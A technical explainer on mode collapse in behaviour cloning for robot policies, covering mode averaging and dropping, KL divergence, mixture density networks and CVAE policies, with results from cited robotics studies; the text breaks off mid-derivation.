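# Mode collapse in behaviour cloning and generative robot policies

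## What does it mean for a robot policy to lose a demonstrated mode?

Behaviour cloning teaches a robot by example. A person or a planning program steers the robot through a task many times, while a computer records what the robot's sensors register (the observation) and which command the robot receives (the action) at every moment. Each recorded run is a demonstration. A neural network then learns, by supervised learning, to output the demonstrated action when it receives the matching observation. The trained network is the robot's policy, and one run of the policy, in a simulator or on the real machine, is a rollout. Behaviour cloning is popular largely because it needs no reward signal or trial and error.

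Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness when demonstrations disagree. Suppose a robot must get past an obstacle, and it went left in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half. Both routes work, so a policy that copied the demonstrators well would sometimes go left and sometimes right. Trained policies often don't do this. Some steer for the middle, where the obstacle is, and others go left every time. Both failures are called mode collapse.

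Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this case with a walking robot in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*. A route planner with a full map of a 5 m by 5 m space supplied about 10,000 demonstrations. The policy receives a map of only the 3 m square around the robot, along with the robot's own state and the goal position, and outputs a distance and a heading. A regression policy, which returns a single action for each observation, learns the average of the demonstrated actions if it trains on squared error. The average of a left detour and a right detour is a heading straight into the obstacle.

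Most current policies predict several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The policy predicts the next k actions, called an action chunk, from one observation. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk without using new observations, and then the policy predicts again. According to the paper, nearly every large robot-training effort since 2023 works this way.

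### What counts as a mode

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give a formal definition. Take one observation s and collect every action that the demonstrators might take there. Suppose these actions all fit inside K(s) sets, C₁(s), C₂(s) and so on, with a gap between any two of them:

Δ(s) = the smallest distance between two different sets Cⱼ(s) and Cₖ(s), with Δ(s) > 0

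Each set is a mode, and the data are multimodal at s if K(s) is 2 or more. (Multimodal here does not refer to combining cameras, touch and language.) The same definition applies to chunks, with whole chunks in place of single actions. Each action's label is the index of the set that contains it, or 0 if no set does. A policy's bridge mass is the probability that it produces an action with label 0.

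Passing the obstacle on the left at 30 cm or at 40 cm is variation within one mode, because no gap in the demonstrated paths separates the two. Modes are defined for each observation, not for the dataset as a whole. If the demonstrators always went left in one corridor and right in another, and the robot can tell the corridors apart, the dataset contains two behaviours but each observation has only one mode.

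In practice, researchers are not given the sets. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) lists the options for each task by hand, such as which of two boxes the robot pushes first. This works when the task's designer planned the options. For ordinary robot datasets, researchers have to estimate the modes from the recordings, and they disagree about how many modes these datasets contain.

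### Where modes come from

The options are often equally good. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) mention an expert with no clear preference between left and right, as well as differences in skill and taste between experts. Jia and colleagues deliberately recruited several people for D3IL, their benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Its obstacle-avoidance task has 24 routes to the finish line, and the dataset contains four demonstrations of each. Datres and colleagues point out that robot arms add a purely geometric source of variation, because several quite different sets of joint angles can put the hand in the same place.

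Other modes come from information that the demonstrator had and the policy lacks. Peng and colleagues' planner had information about the area beyond the robot's 3 m window. Two demonstrations can therefore pass through nearly identical local maps and turn opposite ways, each for a good reason that the robot cannot see. Unlike equally good modes, these may include a turn that is a poor route to the goal in the current scene.

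The missing information can also be in earlier observations. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and found that a person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier, not from the current one. People act on what they saw a moment ago, so the current camera image leaves out part of what drove the action. This does not prove that the data split into separate modes.

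The number of modes also depends on how far ahead the policy predicts. If two routes fork after two seconds, they form a single mode for a policy that predicts only one second of motion. In Peng and colleagues' data, demonstrations from similar states fall into distinct groups of current actions near the start of a run. Later in a run, the current actions overlap, but the paths over the next 20 steps (five seconds of walking) still diverge. Datres and colleagues estimated the modes in their own small dataset, in which a surgical robot has two real options, grasping a piece of bowel tissue on one side of a sensitive spot or the other. They found an average of 1.47 modes per observation for chunks of 10 actions and 2.27 for chunks of 30. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues more generally that as chunks grow, the set of chunks that bring the robot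 closer to its goal typically breaks into more separate pieces, so the policy makes fewer but harder decisions.

### Averaging and dropping

A robot policy can lose a demonstrated mode through mode averaging or mode dropping, which have very different practical consequences. In mode averaging, the policy produces actions that lie between the demonstrated modes. In mode dropping, it produces some of the modes and never, or almost never, the others.

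Averaging modes tends to fail immediately and visibly. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target without touching an obstacle in between. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went around the obstacle to the left and half to the right. The cloned policy pushed the block straight into the obstacle, which none of the demonstrations did. Averaging can still work when the midpoint between two modes happens to be a valid action.

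The tissue-grasping task allows a direct comparison between averaging two modes and dropping one. Datres and colleagues recorded 90 demonstrations, 45 for each side, and ran every policy 20 times on the robot. The regression policy averaged the two sides and reached for the sensitive spot between the safe regions in all 20 rollouts. Another policy had settled on one side during training, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 rollouts.

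Dropping a mode can be harmless, and Ke and colleagues even recommend it. They argue that one good way is enough for many tasks, and that a policy that always turns left around a tree is predictable and safe because demonstrators also turned left.

The argument against dropping a mode is that the remaining one may not always be available. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten policies on Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. They started the block half a turn away from its target, so that rotating it clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well, and every training batch contained both directions in equal numbers. On average, a policy used its preferred direction in 97.6% of its rollouts. The average task score was still about 95%, so the loss can't be detected from the score alone. It would matter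 if a wall or a second object blocked the preferred direction, because the policy would have no alternative. This concern is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues argue for it without testing it, since every option stays open in all their evaluation scenes.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If a policy takes mode k with probability pₖ, its entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

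in bits. A policy that always goes left has an entropy of 0. An even split between two modes gives 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and an even split between 16 gives 4 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats, where 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. If a visible arrow tells the demonstrators which way to go, the conditional entropy of their choice is zero, however evenly left and right occur in the dataset.

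Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, q, stands in for another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log₂ (pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. If the demonstrators go left and right equally often and the policy goes left 98% of the time, the divergence is 1.84 bits with the demonstrators as p and 0.86 bits with the policy as p. If the policy never goes right, the first value becomes infinite, while the second rises only to 1 bit.

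This asymmetry matters because behaviour cloning, when it maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions, in effect minimises the KL divergence with the demonstrators as p. This puts an unlimited penalty on leaving out something the demonstrators did, but no explicit penalty on doing things they never did. Ke and colleagues give a toy example in which an expert picks actions a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner has three possible policies: always a, always b, or a mixture M that occasionally takes a or b and otherwise takes c. Minimising KL with the expert as p selects M. Even if M takes c 80% of the time, its divergence is only 2.3 bits, while that of "always a" is infinite because it leaves out b. With the learner as p, "always a" beats M.

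These problems arise only when the policy cannot represent the demonstrators' distribution or training fails to find it. If the policy matches that distribution exactly, the divergence is zero in both directions.

### Measuring the loss

Success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. Mode coverage, as Datres and colleagues define it, is the share of known modes that the policy reaches in at least one successful rollout. Mode entropy applies the formula above to the modes of the rollouts, often divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. Total variation distance compares the policy's proportions with those of the demonstrators:

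D = ½ Σ |pₖ(policy) − pₖ(demonstrators)|

Mode loss can be measured as the share of rollouts that would have to switch modes to restore the demonstrated proportions. Zhang and colleagues measure it relative to an even split, which gives the same result when the demonstrations are balanced.

If the demonstrations in the obstacle example are evenly split, and 49 of 50 rollouts go left and one goes right, the entropy is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits. The distance is ½ (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.48. The table compares this case with three others, on the assumption that every rollout that picks a side succeeds. In the last column, a collision counts as a separate outcome.

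| 50 rollouts | Success rate | Mode coverage | Mode entropy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 left, 25 right | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 49 left, 1 right | 100% | 100% | 0.14 bits | 0.48 |
| 50 left | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 into the obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

No single column is enough. Success rate does not distinguish the first three rows, and entropy does not distinguish a policy that always goes left from one that always crashes. The 49-to-1 policy has full coverage because of one rollout, which is partly luck, since a policy that goes right 2% of the time has a 36% chance of never doing so in 50 rollouts. Chance also affects the distance, which would average about 0.06 across repeated sets of 50 rollouts even for a policy whose true split is even.

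Papers also differ in which rollouts they count. Datres and colleagues leave failed rollouts out of coverage and entropy on their navigation tasks. Zhang and colleagues sort every rollout by the mode it attempted, whether or not it succeeded. A policy might go left in half its rollouts and succeed every time, but go right in the other half and crash every time. It would have a coverage of 50% by the first method and a perfect distance of 0 by the second.

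Entropy also has to be measured with the starting position fixed. A policy could always go left from starts on one side of the room and right from starts on the other. Its overall entropy would be high, even though it only ever took one route from each start. Jia and colleagues therefore compute the entropy separately for each starting state and then average the results.

### Four navigation tasks with known modes

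Lost modes are easiest to count when the modes are known in advance, so Datres and colleagues built four simulated tasks with known modes. In each task, a point moves through a unit square with obstacles. Each task has 1,000 demonstrations, spread evenly over the modes.

| Task | Modes | Layout | Entropy of an even split | Demonstrations per mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | two circular paths around obstacles | 1 bit | 500 |
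| Sequential | 4 | two either-or decisions in a row, among three obstacles | 2 bits | 250 |
| Radial | 16 | one start, sixteen evenly spaced goals, obstacles between neighbouring directions | 4 bits | about 62 |
| Corridor | 16 | one start, one endpoint, sixteen corridors formed by fifteen obstacles | 4 bits | about 62 |

The policy receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which shows the starting point, the obstacles and the goals. From that image alone, it predicts the whole path as a single chunk of 60 two-dimensional steps. This is stricter than normal robot practice, where the policy predicts again as the robot moves. If its first prediction at a fork doesn't clearly follow one route, a later one still can, once a small drift has carried the robot to one side. The two 16-mode tasks also have far fewer examples of each route, so a poor result on them may reflect the small amount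 of data as much as the number of modes.

A rollout succeeds if its path touches no obstacle, ends within 0.1 of the endpoint of a valid mode, and is at least 0.8 times as long as the average demonstrated path. The length rule excludes paths that reach an endpoint without following any real route. Datres and colleagues ran 200 rollouts at each of the last five checkpoints of a training run, 1,000 in all, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

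## Why do Gaussian and mixture policies average or drop modes?

A regression policy loses modes because of its loss, the measure of error that training makes as small as possible. Suppose the demonstrators took various actions a at one observation, and the policy can return only a single action c. If m is the mean of the demonstrated actions, the average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(a − c)²] = E[(a − m)²] + (m − c)²

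The first part is the variance of the demonstrated actions, which does not depend on the policy. The second part is zero when c = m, so the best single prediction is the mean, even if no demonstration contains that action.

Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, at steering position 0. Half of the demonstrated actions cluster around −1 (left) and half around +1 (right), each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Always returning the mean action, 0, drives the robot into the obstacle, but its average squared error is 1.01, about half the 2.01 from always returning +1, a safe right turn.

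The same thing happens with joint angles. Datres and colleagues point out that two arm postures can put the hand in the same place while their average puts it somewhere else. If an arm with two equal links can reach a cup with its elbow bent 60° up or 60° down, the average elbow angle is 0°, which straightens the arm fully and makes the hand overshoot the cup.

Training on absolute error, |a − c|, gives the median instead of the mean. The slope of the average absolute error at c is the share of demonstrated actions below c minus the share above it, so the error is smallest where the two shares are equal. In the balanced example, they are equal at nearly every point between the two clusters, and the average error is about 1 at all of these points. The policy's output then depends on chance details of training and may still be 0. If 60% of the demonstrators go left, the mean is −0.2 but the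 median is −0.90, which is a normal left turn. Absolute error therefore drops the minority mode when the other mode has a majority.

When actions have several dimensions, the policy takes the median of each dimension separately, and the result can lie outside every mode. For example, if the demonstrations contain the actions (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1) equally often, the policy outputs (1, 1), which nobody demonstrated.

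These calculations assume many recorded actions for one observation, but real recordings rarely contain the same camera image twice. Averaging still occurs because a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it blends the actions recorded at neighbouring observations. During a rollout, a small drift to one side can still make the policy stop averaging.

### A single Gaussian

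A Gaussian policy outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each observation, and the robot draws a random action from that bell curve. Maximum-likelihood training picks the μ and σ that make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. For one demonstrated action, the loss is

−log N(a; μ, σ²) = log σ + (a − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

Setting the derivatives of the average loss to zero gives μ = E[a] and σ² = E[(a − μ)²], so the fitted Gaussian has the same mean and variance as all the demonstrated actions together. In the steering example, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1.01, which is the sum of the variance within the clusters (0.01) and the variance between their centres (1). The policy's standard deviation is therefore about 1.005.

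About 19% of this policy's samples fall within 0.2 of either −1 or +1, compared with 95% of the demonstrated actions. About 38% fall within 0.5 of the obstacle, compared with fewer than one in a million demonstrated actions. If the robot takes μ instead of sampling, it always steers straight at the obstacle, like the regression policy.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL, the KL divergence with the demonstrators' distribution as its first argument. Reverse KL puts the policy first. The table compares two Gaussian policies on the steering example, one that covers both clusters and one that copies only the right-hand cluster.

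| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 2.3 bits | 26 bits |
| Mean +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 143 bits | 1 bit |

Forward KL strongly favours the wide Gaussian because half of the demonstrations are left turns, and each one is about 20 standard deviations from the narrow Gaussian's mean. Reverse KL averages only over the policy's own actions. The narrow policy takes actions that the demonstrators also took, but twice as often, so its reverse KL is one bit. The wide policy's reverse KL is 26 bits because it often produces actions near 0, which the demonstrators almost never took. A Gaussian at −1 has the same reverse KL as one at +1, so which mode the policy keeps depends on where training starts.

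In *Expected Information Maximization*, Becker, Arenz and Neumann (2020) show the difference on a simulated robot arm that can reach a target by passing above or below an obstacle. They fitted a single Gaussian to the joint angles of the demonstrations. The forward-KL fit hit the obstacle and missed the target, while the reverse-KL fit reached the target by only one of the two routes.

### Mixture density networks

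A policy with a separate bell curve for each mode would not have to choose between averaging and dropping. Christopher Bishop introduced such a model, the mixture density network, in 1994. For each observation s, the network outputs K Gaussians, called components. Component k has a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The probability density of an action is

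p(a | s) = Σₖ πₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²)

and the loss is −log p(a | s). To act, the policy picks a component at random according to the weights and then draws an action from that component's Gaussian. Two components with equal weights, means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 0.1 reproduce the steering example exactly, so both KL divergences are zero.

Training doesn't always find this solution. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, analyse the training through each component's responsibility for a demonstrated action:

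ρₖ = πₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(a; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

This is the share of the action's probability that comes from component k, and the shares add up to 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to a component's mean is

∂L/∂μₖ = ρₖ (μₖ − a) / σₖ²

Gradient descent pulls every component's mean towards each demonstrated action, in proportion to that component's responsibility for the action. A component's weight rises when its responsibility is larger than its current weight and falls when it is smaller.

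In a successful run, one component starts slightly nearer to +1. It has slightly more responsibility for the right turns, so they pull it further right, which raises its responsibility for them. The other component moves left in the same way.

### How mixture training fails

Components that start close together can stay together. If two components have identical weights, means and standard deviations, each has half the responsibility for every action. Their gradients are then equal, and they remain copies of each other. Random starting values normally break the tie, but the push that separates the components can be very weak. Put their means at +d and −d, with d small, and give both the variance σ². Averaged over the demonstrations, the push on the first mean away from the second is roughly

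(d / 2σ²) × (E[a²] / σ² − 1)

In the steering example, E[a²] is 1.01. If the components are narrow, the push is positive and they separate. If their variance first grows to 1.01, the best value for a single Gaussian, the push almost vanishes and both components stay centred on the obstacle for a long time.

Components can also start too far from the data. Suppose two components have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.3, one with its mean at 0.5 and the other at 3. For a demonstrated action at +1, the distant component has a responsibility of less than one in a billion, so its mean hardly moves. Its weight also falls, which lowers its responsibility further and leaves the nearby component to cover all the data.

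Chen and colleagues used the entropy of the learned weights to detect runs in which one component gets nearly all the weight. They first fitted two components to points from two well-separated clusters, where equal weights would give 1 bit. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.1, the entropy was only 0.014 bits, because one component covered both clusters. Learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 gave 0.99 and 0.97 bits. This measure doesn't reveal identical components, because they share the weight equally, which gives the maximum entropy.

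In a harder test, the correct output for each input lay on one of two mirrored sine waves with equal probability, and a neural network had to predict the mixture. The average entropy over five training runs was 0.60, 0.80 and 0.60 bits at three learning rates, with large differences between runs. These averages and spreads match what would happen if two, one and two of the five runs collapsed completely (0 bits) and the others found both waves (1 bit). The same network trained on the same data can therefore separate the modes or average them, depending on the random start.

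Their remedy, a form of natural gradient descent, multiplies the step for each mean by σₖ²/πₖ. This cancels the division by σₖ² that makes wide components slow to move, and it gives larger steps to components with small weights. With this change, the entropy reached 1 bit in the sine-wave test at all three learning rates. The tests used synthetic data, images of digits and standard regression datasets, so it is unclear how much the method would help a robot policy.

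Another remedy is to add terms to the loss. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, a 2026 study of human behaviour models for robot learning, trains a 15-component mixture network with one term that favours equal average responsibility across each training batch and another that penalises overlap between components. These terms should keep components in use, but they don't guarantee several modes for each observation. A network could satisfy both terms by using one component in left-hand corridors and another in right-hand corridors. Equal use is also the wrong target if the demonstrators prefer one mode.

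A component can also shrink onto a single recorded action. If its mean equals that action, the density there is proportional to 1/σ, so the loss for that action falls without limit as σ approaches zero, while another component can cover the remaining data. Each tenfold reduction in σ lowers the loss on that action by 2.3 nats per dimension, or 161 nats for a chunk of ten actions with seven joint angles each. Training therefore strongly favours memorising one demonstration, and the calculation may break down numerically. A lower limit on σ reduces both problems.

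Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy*, replace the likelihood with a score that stays finite. For a single action dimension, the score is

E|X − a| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent samples from the policy and a is the demonstrated action. Lower is better. The first term rewards samples close to the demonstration, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other. As σ approaches zero for a single component, the score approaches the ordinary absolute error. In the steering example, the correct two-component mixture has an average score of 0.53, the wide Gaussian 0.60 and a policy that always turns right 1.0. The correct answer still wins, although its lead over the wide Gaussian is fairly small.

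Finally, the network may have too few components. With routes at −1, +1 and +5 but only two components, the best forward-KL fit uses one component for +5 and spreads the other over −1 and +1, centred on the obstacle. Having enough components does not guarantee a good fit either. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem that every poor local minimum of a Gaussian mixture's likelihood combines two patterns: one component covering several true clusters, and several components covering one cluster.

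Researchers mostly choose the number of components by experience. Fujita and colleagues used four, because some weights stayed near zero when they used more. *Co-policy* (2026), which describes a robot that plays music with people, uses six as a practical setting and leaves a systematic choice to future work.

### Combinations that nobody demonstrated

Actions usually have several dimensions, and the policy has to choose the same mode in all of them. Suppose that in half of the demonstrations the robot passes an obstacle on the left and turns its gripper left, and in the other half it passes on the right and turns its gripper right. A policy with a separate mixture for each dimension can learn to move left half the time and turn the gripper left half the time. But if it samples the two dimensions independently, half of its actions combine a movement to one side with a gripper turn to the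 other.

The problem grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If two equally common modes differ in all D dimensions, choosing independently in each dimension matches one of the modes with probability 2/2ᴰ. This is 1.6% for seven joint angles and about one in 500,000 for a chunk of ten two-dimensional actions.

The standard solution is to pick one component for the whole action or chunk. The dimensions can then vary independently around that component's mean, because the component already determines the mode. *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer* (Sheebaelhamd, Tschannen and colleagues, 2025) uses this design. The design still treats the dimensions as independent within a component, so the policy may need several components to describe one mode in which two joints always move together.

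The loss also affects whether a policy learns which movements go together. Fujita and colleagues' policy shares its mixture components across all the joint angles, but their loss adds up a separate score for each dimension. On average, that sum depends only on how each dimension varies by itself. A mixture that always pairs left movements with right gripper turns, and right movements with left turns, therefore scores exactly as well as one with the correct pairs. The policy can represent the correct pairs, but this part of the loss doesn't favour them. Likelihood does, because it scores the whole action at once.

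### Mixture policies on robot tasks

The best-known early test is in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the robomimic software. The study trained recurrent policies, which have a memory of earlier observations, to output either a Gaussian mixture or a single action. One set of demonstrations came from a single experienced operator (200 per task) and another from six operators of varying skill (300 per task). In the Square task, an arm places a square nut on a rod. In Transport, two arms work together to move a hammer from one container to another. The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over the best checkpoints from three training runs.

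| Task and input | One operator: mixture | One operator: single action | Six operators: mixture | Six operators: single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | 84.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 58.0% |
| Transport, object positions | 71.3% | 69.3% | 65.3% | 27.3% |
| Square, camera images | 82.0% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 61.3% |
| Transport, camera images | 72.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 41.0% |

With one operator, the mixture made almost no difference. With six, it raised the success rate by 15 to 38 points in three of the four comparisons and had no real effect in the fourth. This is what we would expect if the operators used different methods and the regression policy averaged them. However, Mandlekar and colleagues didn't record which methods the policies used. Their six operators also differed in skill, and a mixture can assign clumsy movements to a separate component, which may help even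 without distinct modes.

During rollouts, these policies replace the learned standard deviations with 0.0001, so the robot picks a component at random and follows its mean almost exactly. With the learned standard deviations, the success rate was lower in five of eight comparisons, the same in one and slightly higher in two. The largest drop was from 65.3% to 54.7%, on the Transport task with demonstrations from six operators and object positions as input.

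Later studies often found that mixture policies performed poorly, which Sheebaelhamd and colleagues attribute to the recurrent networks in those policies. They put a mixture output on a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, and compared it with diffusion policies and policies based on discrete codes. In Kitchen, where a simulated arm attempts four household tasks per run, the mixture policy completed 3.84 on average, and the best competitor, a discrete-code policy, completed 3.66. The mixture policy had the best result on six of the seven tasks without a specified goal. The exception was a block-pushing task, in which it pushed 1.77 of 2 blocks to their targets and a diffusion policy pushed 1.93. The order in which the mixture policy completed tasks varied about as much as it did for the other policies, or more.

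The starting values seem to matter a lot. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues place the components' initial means as far apart as possible within the action range, which is −1 to 1 in each dimension. They give each component a variance of 1, wide enough for it to have some responsibility for every action. They report that this initialisation is the key to stable results with different numbers of components, though they give no figures for a policy without it.

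With this start, 2, 4, 8 and 16 components gave nearly the same success rates. In Kitchen, the entropy of the task order rose by 18% from two components to four and then stayed about constant. Many of the extra components fell out of use during training, which was harmless here because the remaining ones were enough. In the two tasks where active modes were counted, only one mode was active during about 70% of a rollout. A policy may therefore need several components only at a few decision points.

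Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also shrink the variances by a factor of a million during rollouts. Compared with ordinary sampling, this raised success by about 7% in Kitchen and 6.5% in Push-T, and reduced the variety of behaviour in Kitchen by 2%. However, if two components share one broad mode, shrinking their variances removes the actions between their means. In two or more dimensions, overlapping components can also produce an extra peak that lies on neither mean, and shrinking the variances removes that too. Searching for the actual peaks avoids both problems, but it had similar success rates in the researchers' tests, probably because the components were already far apart.

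Fujita and colleagues tested mixture policies on a real robot arm that reached around an obstacle to grasp a plastic bottle. They recorded 48 demonstrations, eight on each side for each of three bottle positions, and ran each policy 200 times across five positions. They counted a run as mode averaging if the arm hit the front of the obstacle or moved in a direction that suited neither route.

| Policy output | Runs with mode averaging |
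|---|---|
| Single action (regression) | 7.0% |
| Single Gaussian | 2.5% |
| Mixture trained on likelihood | 1.5% |
| Mixtures trained on the energy score | 0–2.5% |

These failure rates are much lower than the steering example might suggest. The regression policy failed this way in only 14 of 200 runs. It has a memory of earlier observations, and its internal states for left and right routes separated after about 17 time steps (1.7 seconds), so it probably committed to whichever side the arm had drifted towards. In theory, the regression policy and the single Gaussian have the same central prediction, which doesn't explain why the regression policy failed 14 times and the single Gaussian only 5. The difference may partly be chance.

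The energy-score mixtures succeeded in about 70% of runs, more than any of the other three outputs. The likelihood-trained mixture averaged modes about as rarely, but it succeeded less often, mainly because many of its grasps were inaccurate.

In a second task, grasping a moving object, the robot arm sometimes shook. Fujita and colleagues' policy combines the components' outputs according to their weights, and they suspect that rapid changes in the weights caused the shaking. A different formula made the weights change more slowly, which reduced the shaking but lowered the success rate. Combining the outputs also reintroduces averaging whenever the weights are balanced. For example, two equally weighted components at −1 and +1 produce an action of 0. The policy avoids the obstacle only if one weight is already close to 1.

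### Training mixtures on reverse KL

A mixture with too few components averages modes under forward KL and drops some under reverse KL. Reverse KL is harder to calculate because it requires the probability that the demonstrators would have taken the policy's own actions, and recordings contain only the actions the demonstrators took.

Becker and colleagues estimate the missing quantity with a classifier that distinguishes the policy's actions from the demonstrated ones. If the classifier is accurate, its raw output equals log(q/p), where q is the policy's probability density and p is the demonstrators'. Each component then shifts towards actions where this ratio is low, which the demonstrators took more often than the policy does. A penalty keeps each shift small, because the estimate is only reliable near the policy's current actions. The classifier then retrains on the new policy, and the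 cycle repeats.

Becker and colleagues compared this with expectation maximisation (EM), which fits mixtures by maximum likelihood. EM alternates between calculating the responsibilities and holding them fixed while it fits each component to its share of the data. In a simulated task with three obstacles, a path could pass above or below each one, which gives eight modes. About 13% of the demonstrated paths hit an obstacle. With four components, the EM policy averaged several routes. Even with eight components, enough for one per mode, it missed some modes and averaged others. The reverse-KL policy had a fairly high success rate even with few components, because it left out the routes it had no component for.

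*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) gets a similar effect without a classifier by reweighting the demonstrations. With one component, each round of training first weights every demonstration in proportion to p(a | s)^(1/η), where p is the policy's current probability density and η is a hyperparameter. It then fits the policy to the weighted demonstrations. Actions that the policy already reproduces well count for more in the next round.

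The steering example shows the effect of η if we treat the two clusters as single points at −1 and +1 and fix the policy's standard deviation at 1. If the current mean is μ, the next mean is tanh(μ/η). With η = 0.1 and a starting mean of 0.1, the mean moves to 0.76 after one round and almost exactly to +1 after two, so the policy drops the left mode. If η is greater than 1, the mean moves closer to 0 each round, and the policy averages the modes, as under maximum likelihood.

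The full method has many components, each with its own weights for the demonstrations. An additional term lowers a demonstration's weight for one component if another already covers it, and the objective favours covering the whole dataset. Together, the components therefore recover the modes that a single component would drop. Blessing and colleagues used 50 components with a fixed standard deviation, which prevents components from shrinking onto single points.

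The experiments compared three ways of training mixtures on simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. Like the one in D3IL, the obstacle task has 24 routes. In the block task, the robot pushes two blocks into two target zones, which it can do in four ways. The entropies are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Obstacles: success | Obstacles: entropy | Blocks: success | Blocks: entropy | Table tennis: success |
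|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on likelihood | 20.0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 3.1% |
| EM | 67.5% | 0.90 | 45.8% | 0.71 | 72.5% |
| Information Maximizing Curriculum | 85.5% | 0.93 | 52.1% | 0.65 | 87.0% |

Gradient descent had a success rate of only 20% on the obstacle task, with a standard deviation of 42 points between runs. This is the spread we would see if two of the ten runs always succeeded and the other eight always failed. The entropy of 0 means that even the successful runs used a single route. EM did far better, although it also maximises likelihood, which favours covering all the routes. Most of the gap must therefore come from how training searched for a solution. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' good results with gradient descent and widely spaced starting means support this explanation.

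Reverse KL's advantage over EM was clearest when the mixture had few components. With one or five components on the obstacle task, EM averaged routes and mostly failed, while Blessing and colleagues' reverse-KL policy succeeded often but used fewer routes. With 50 components, its success rate on the obstacle task was still 18 points higher than EM's, with about the same entropy. On the block task, it was only 6 points higher, with slightly lower entropy.

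## When does a continuous latent variable stop carrying the mode?

A mixture policy represents the modes in its output as a set of bell curves, whereas a latent-variable policy selects the mode through an extra input. Its network receives the observation s and a code z, the latent variable, and different codes can lead to different actions. In the steering example, the network could turn left when z is negative and right when z is positive. Sampling z with even odds of either sign would then reproduce both modes.

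The demonstrations aren't labelled with codes, so the model has to learn them during training. The robot must also be able to pick sensible codes by itself after training. The standard method for doing both is the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE).

### How a CVAE policy works

A CVAE has three parts. The encoder network takes the observation and the demonstrated action, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in z. The prior is the distribution z is drawn from when there is no demonstrated action to encode. It is often a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder turns an observation and a value of z into an action or a chunk.

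In each training step, the encoder processes a demonstrated action a, the computer draws a random z from the resulting bell curve, and the decoder predicts an action f(z, s). The loss is

L = |a − f(z, s)| + β × KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s))

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is the prior. The first term, the reconstruction loss, is small if the decoder can recover the demonstrated action from the code. The second term pulls the encoder's output towards the prior, and the KL weight β sets how hard it pulls. With a standard normal prior, the penalty for each number in z is

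½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. The logarithm is natural, so the penalty is in nats.

At deployment there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the robot draws z from the prior and passes it to the decoder. Without the KL penalty, the encoder could use codes during training that the prior almost never produces, and the decoder would receive codes at deployment that it was not trained on.

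The loss also has a statistical justification, which *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) writes out. The log-probability of a demonstrated action is at least

E[log π(a | z, s)] − KL(q(z | a, s) ‖ p(z | s))

where π is the decoder's distribution over actions, so raising this lower bound is an indirect form of maximum-likelihood training. If the decoder's errors follow a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell curve) with average size b, then −log π is |a − f(z, s)| / b plus a constant. Multiplying everything by b gives the loss above with β = b. A large β therefore amounts to assuming that the demonstrations are very noisy, and a policy that assumes a lot of noise has little reason to record which way the demonstrator went.

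CVAE policies predate the current robot policies that predict action chunks. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) used a CVAE to clone varied demonstrations, then adjusted the distribution of z to suit new environments.

### What the KL penalty charges for

The penalty does two jobs, and only one of them helps at deployment. For one observation, let q(z | s) be the blend of the encoder's outputs over all the actions that the demonstrators took there. The logarithm inside the KL divergence then splits into two parts:

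log [q(z | a, s) / p(z | s)] = log [q(z | a, s) / q(z | s)] + log [q(z | s) / p(z | s)]

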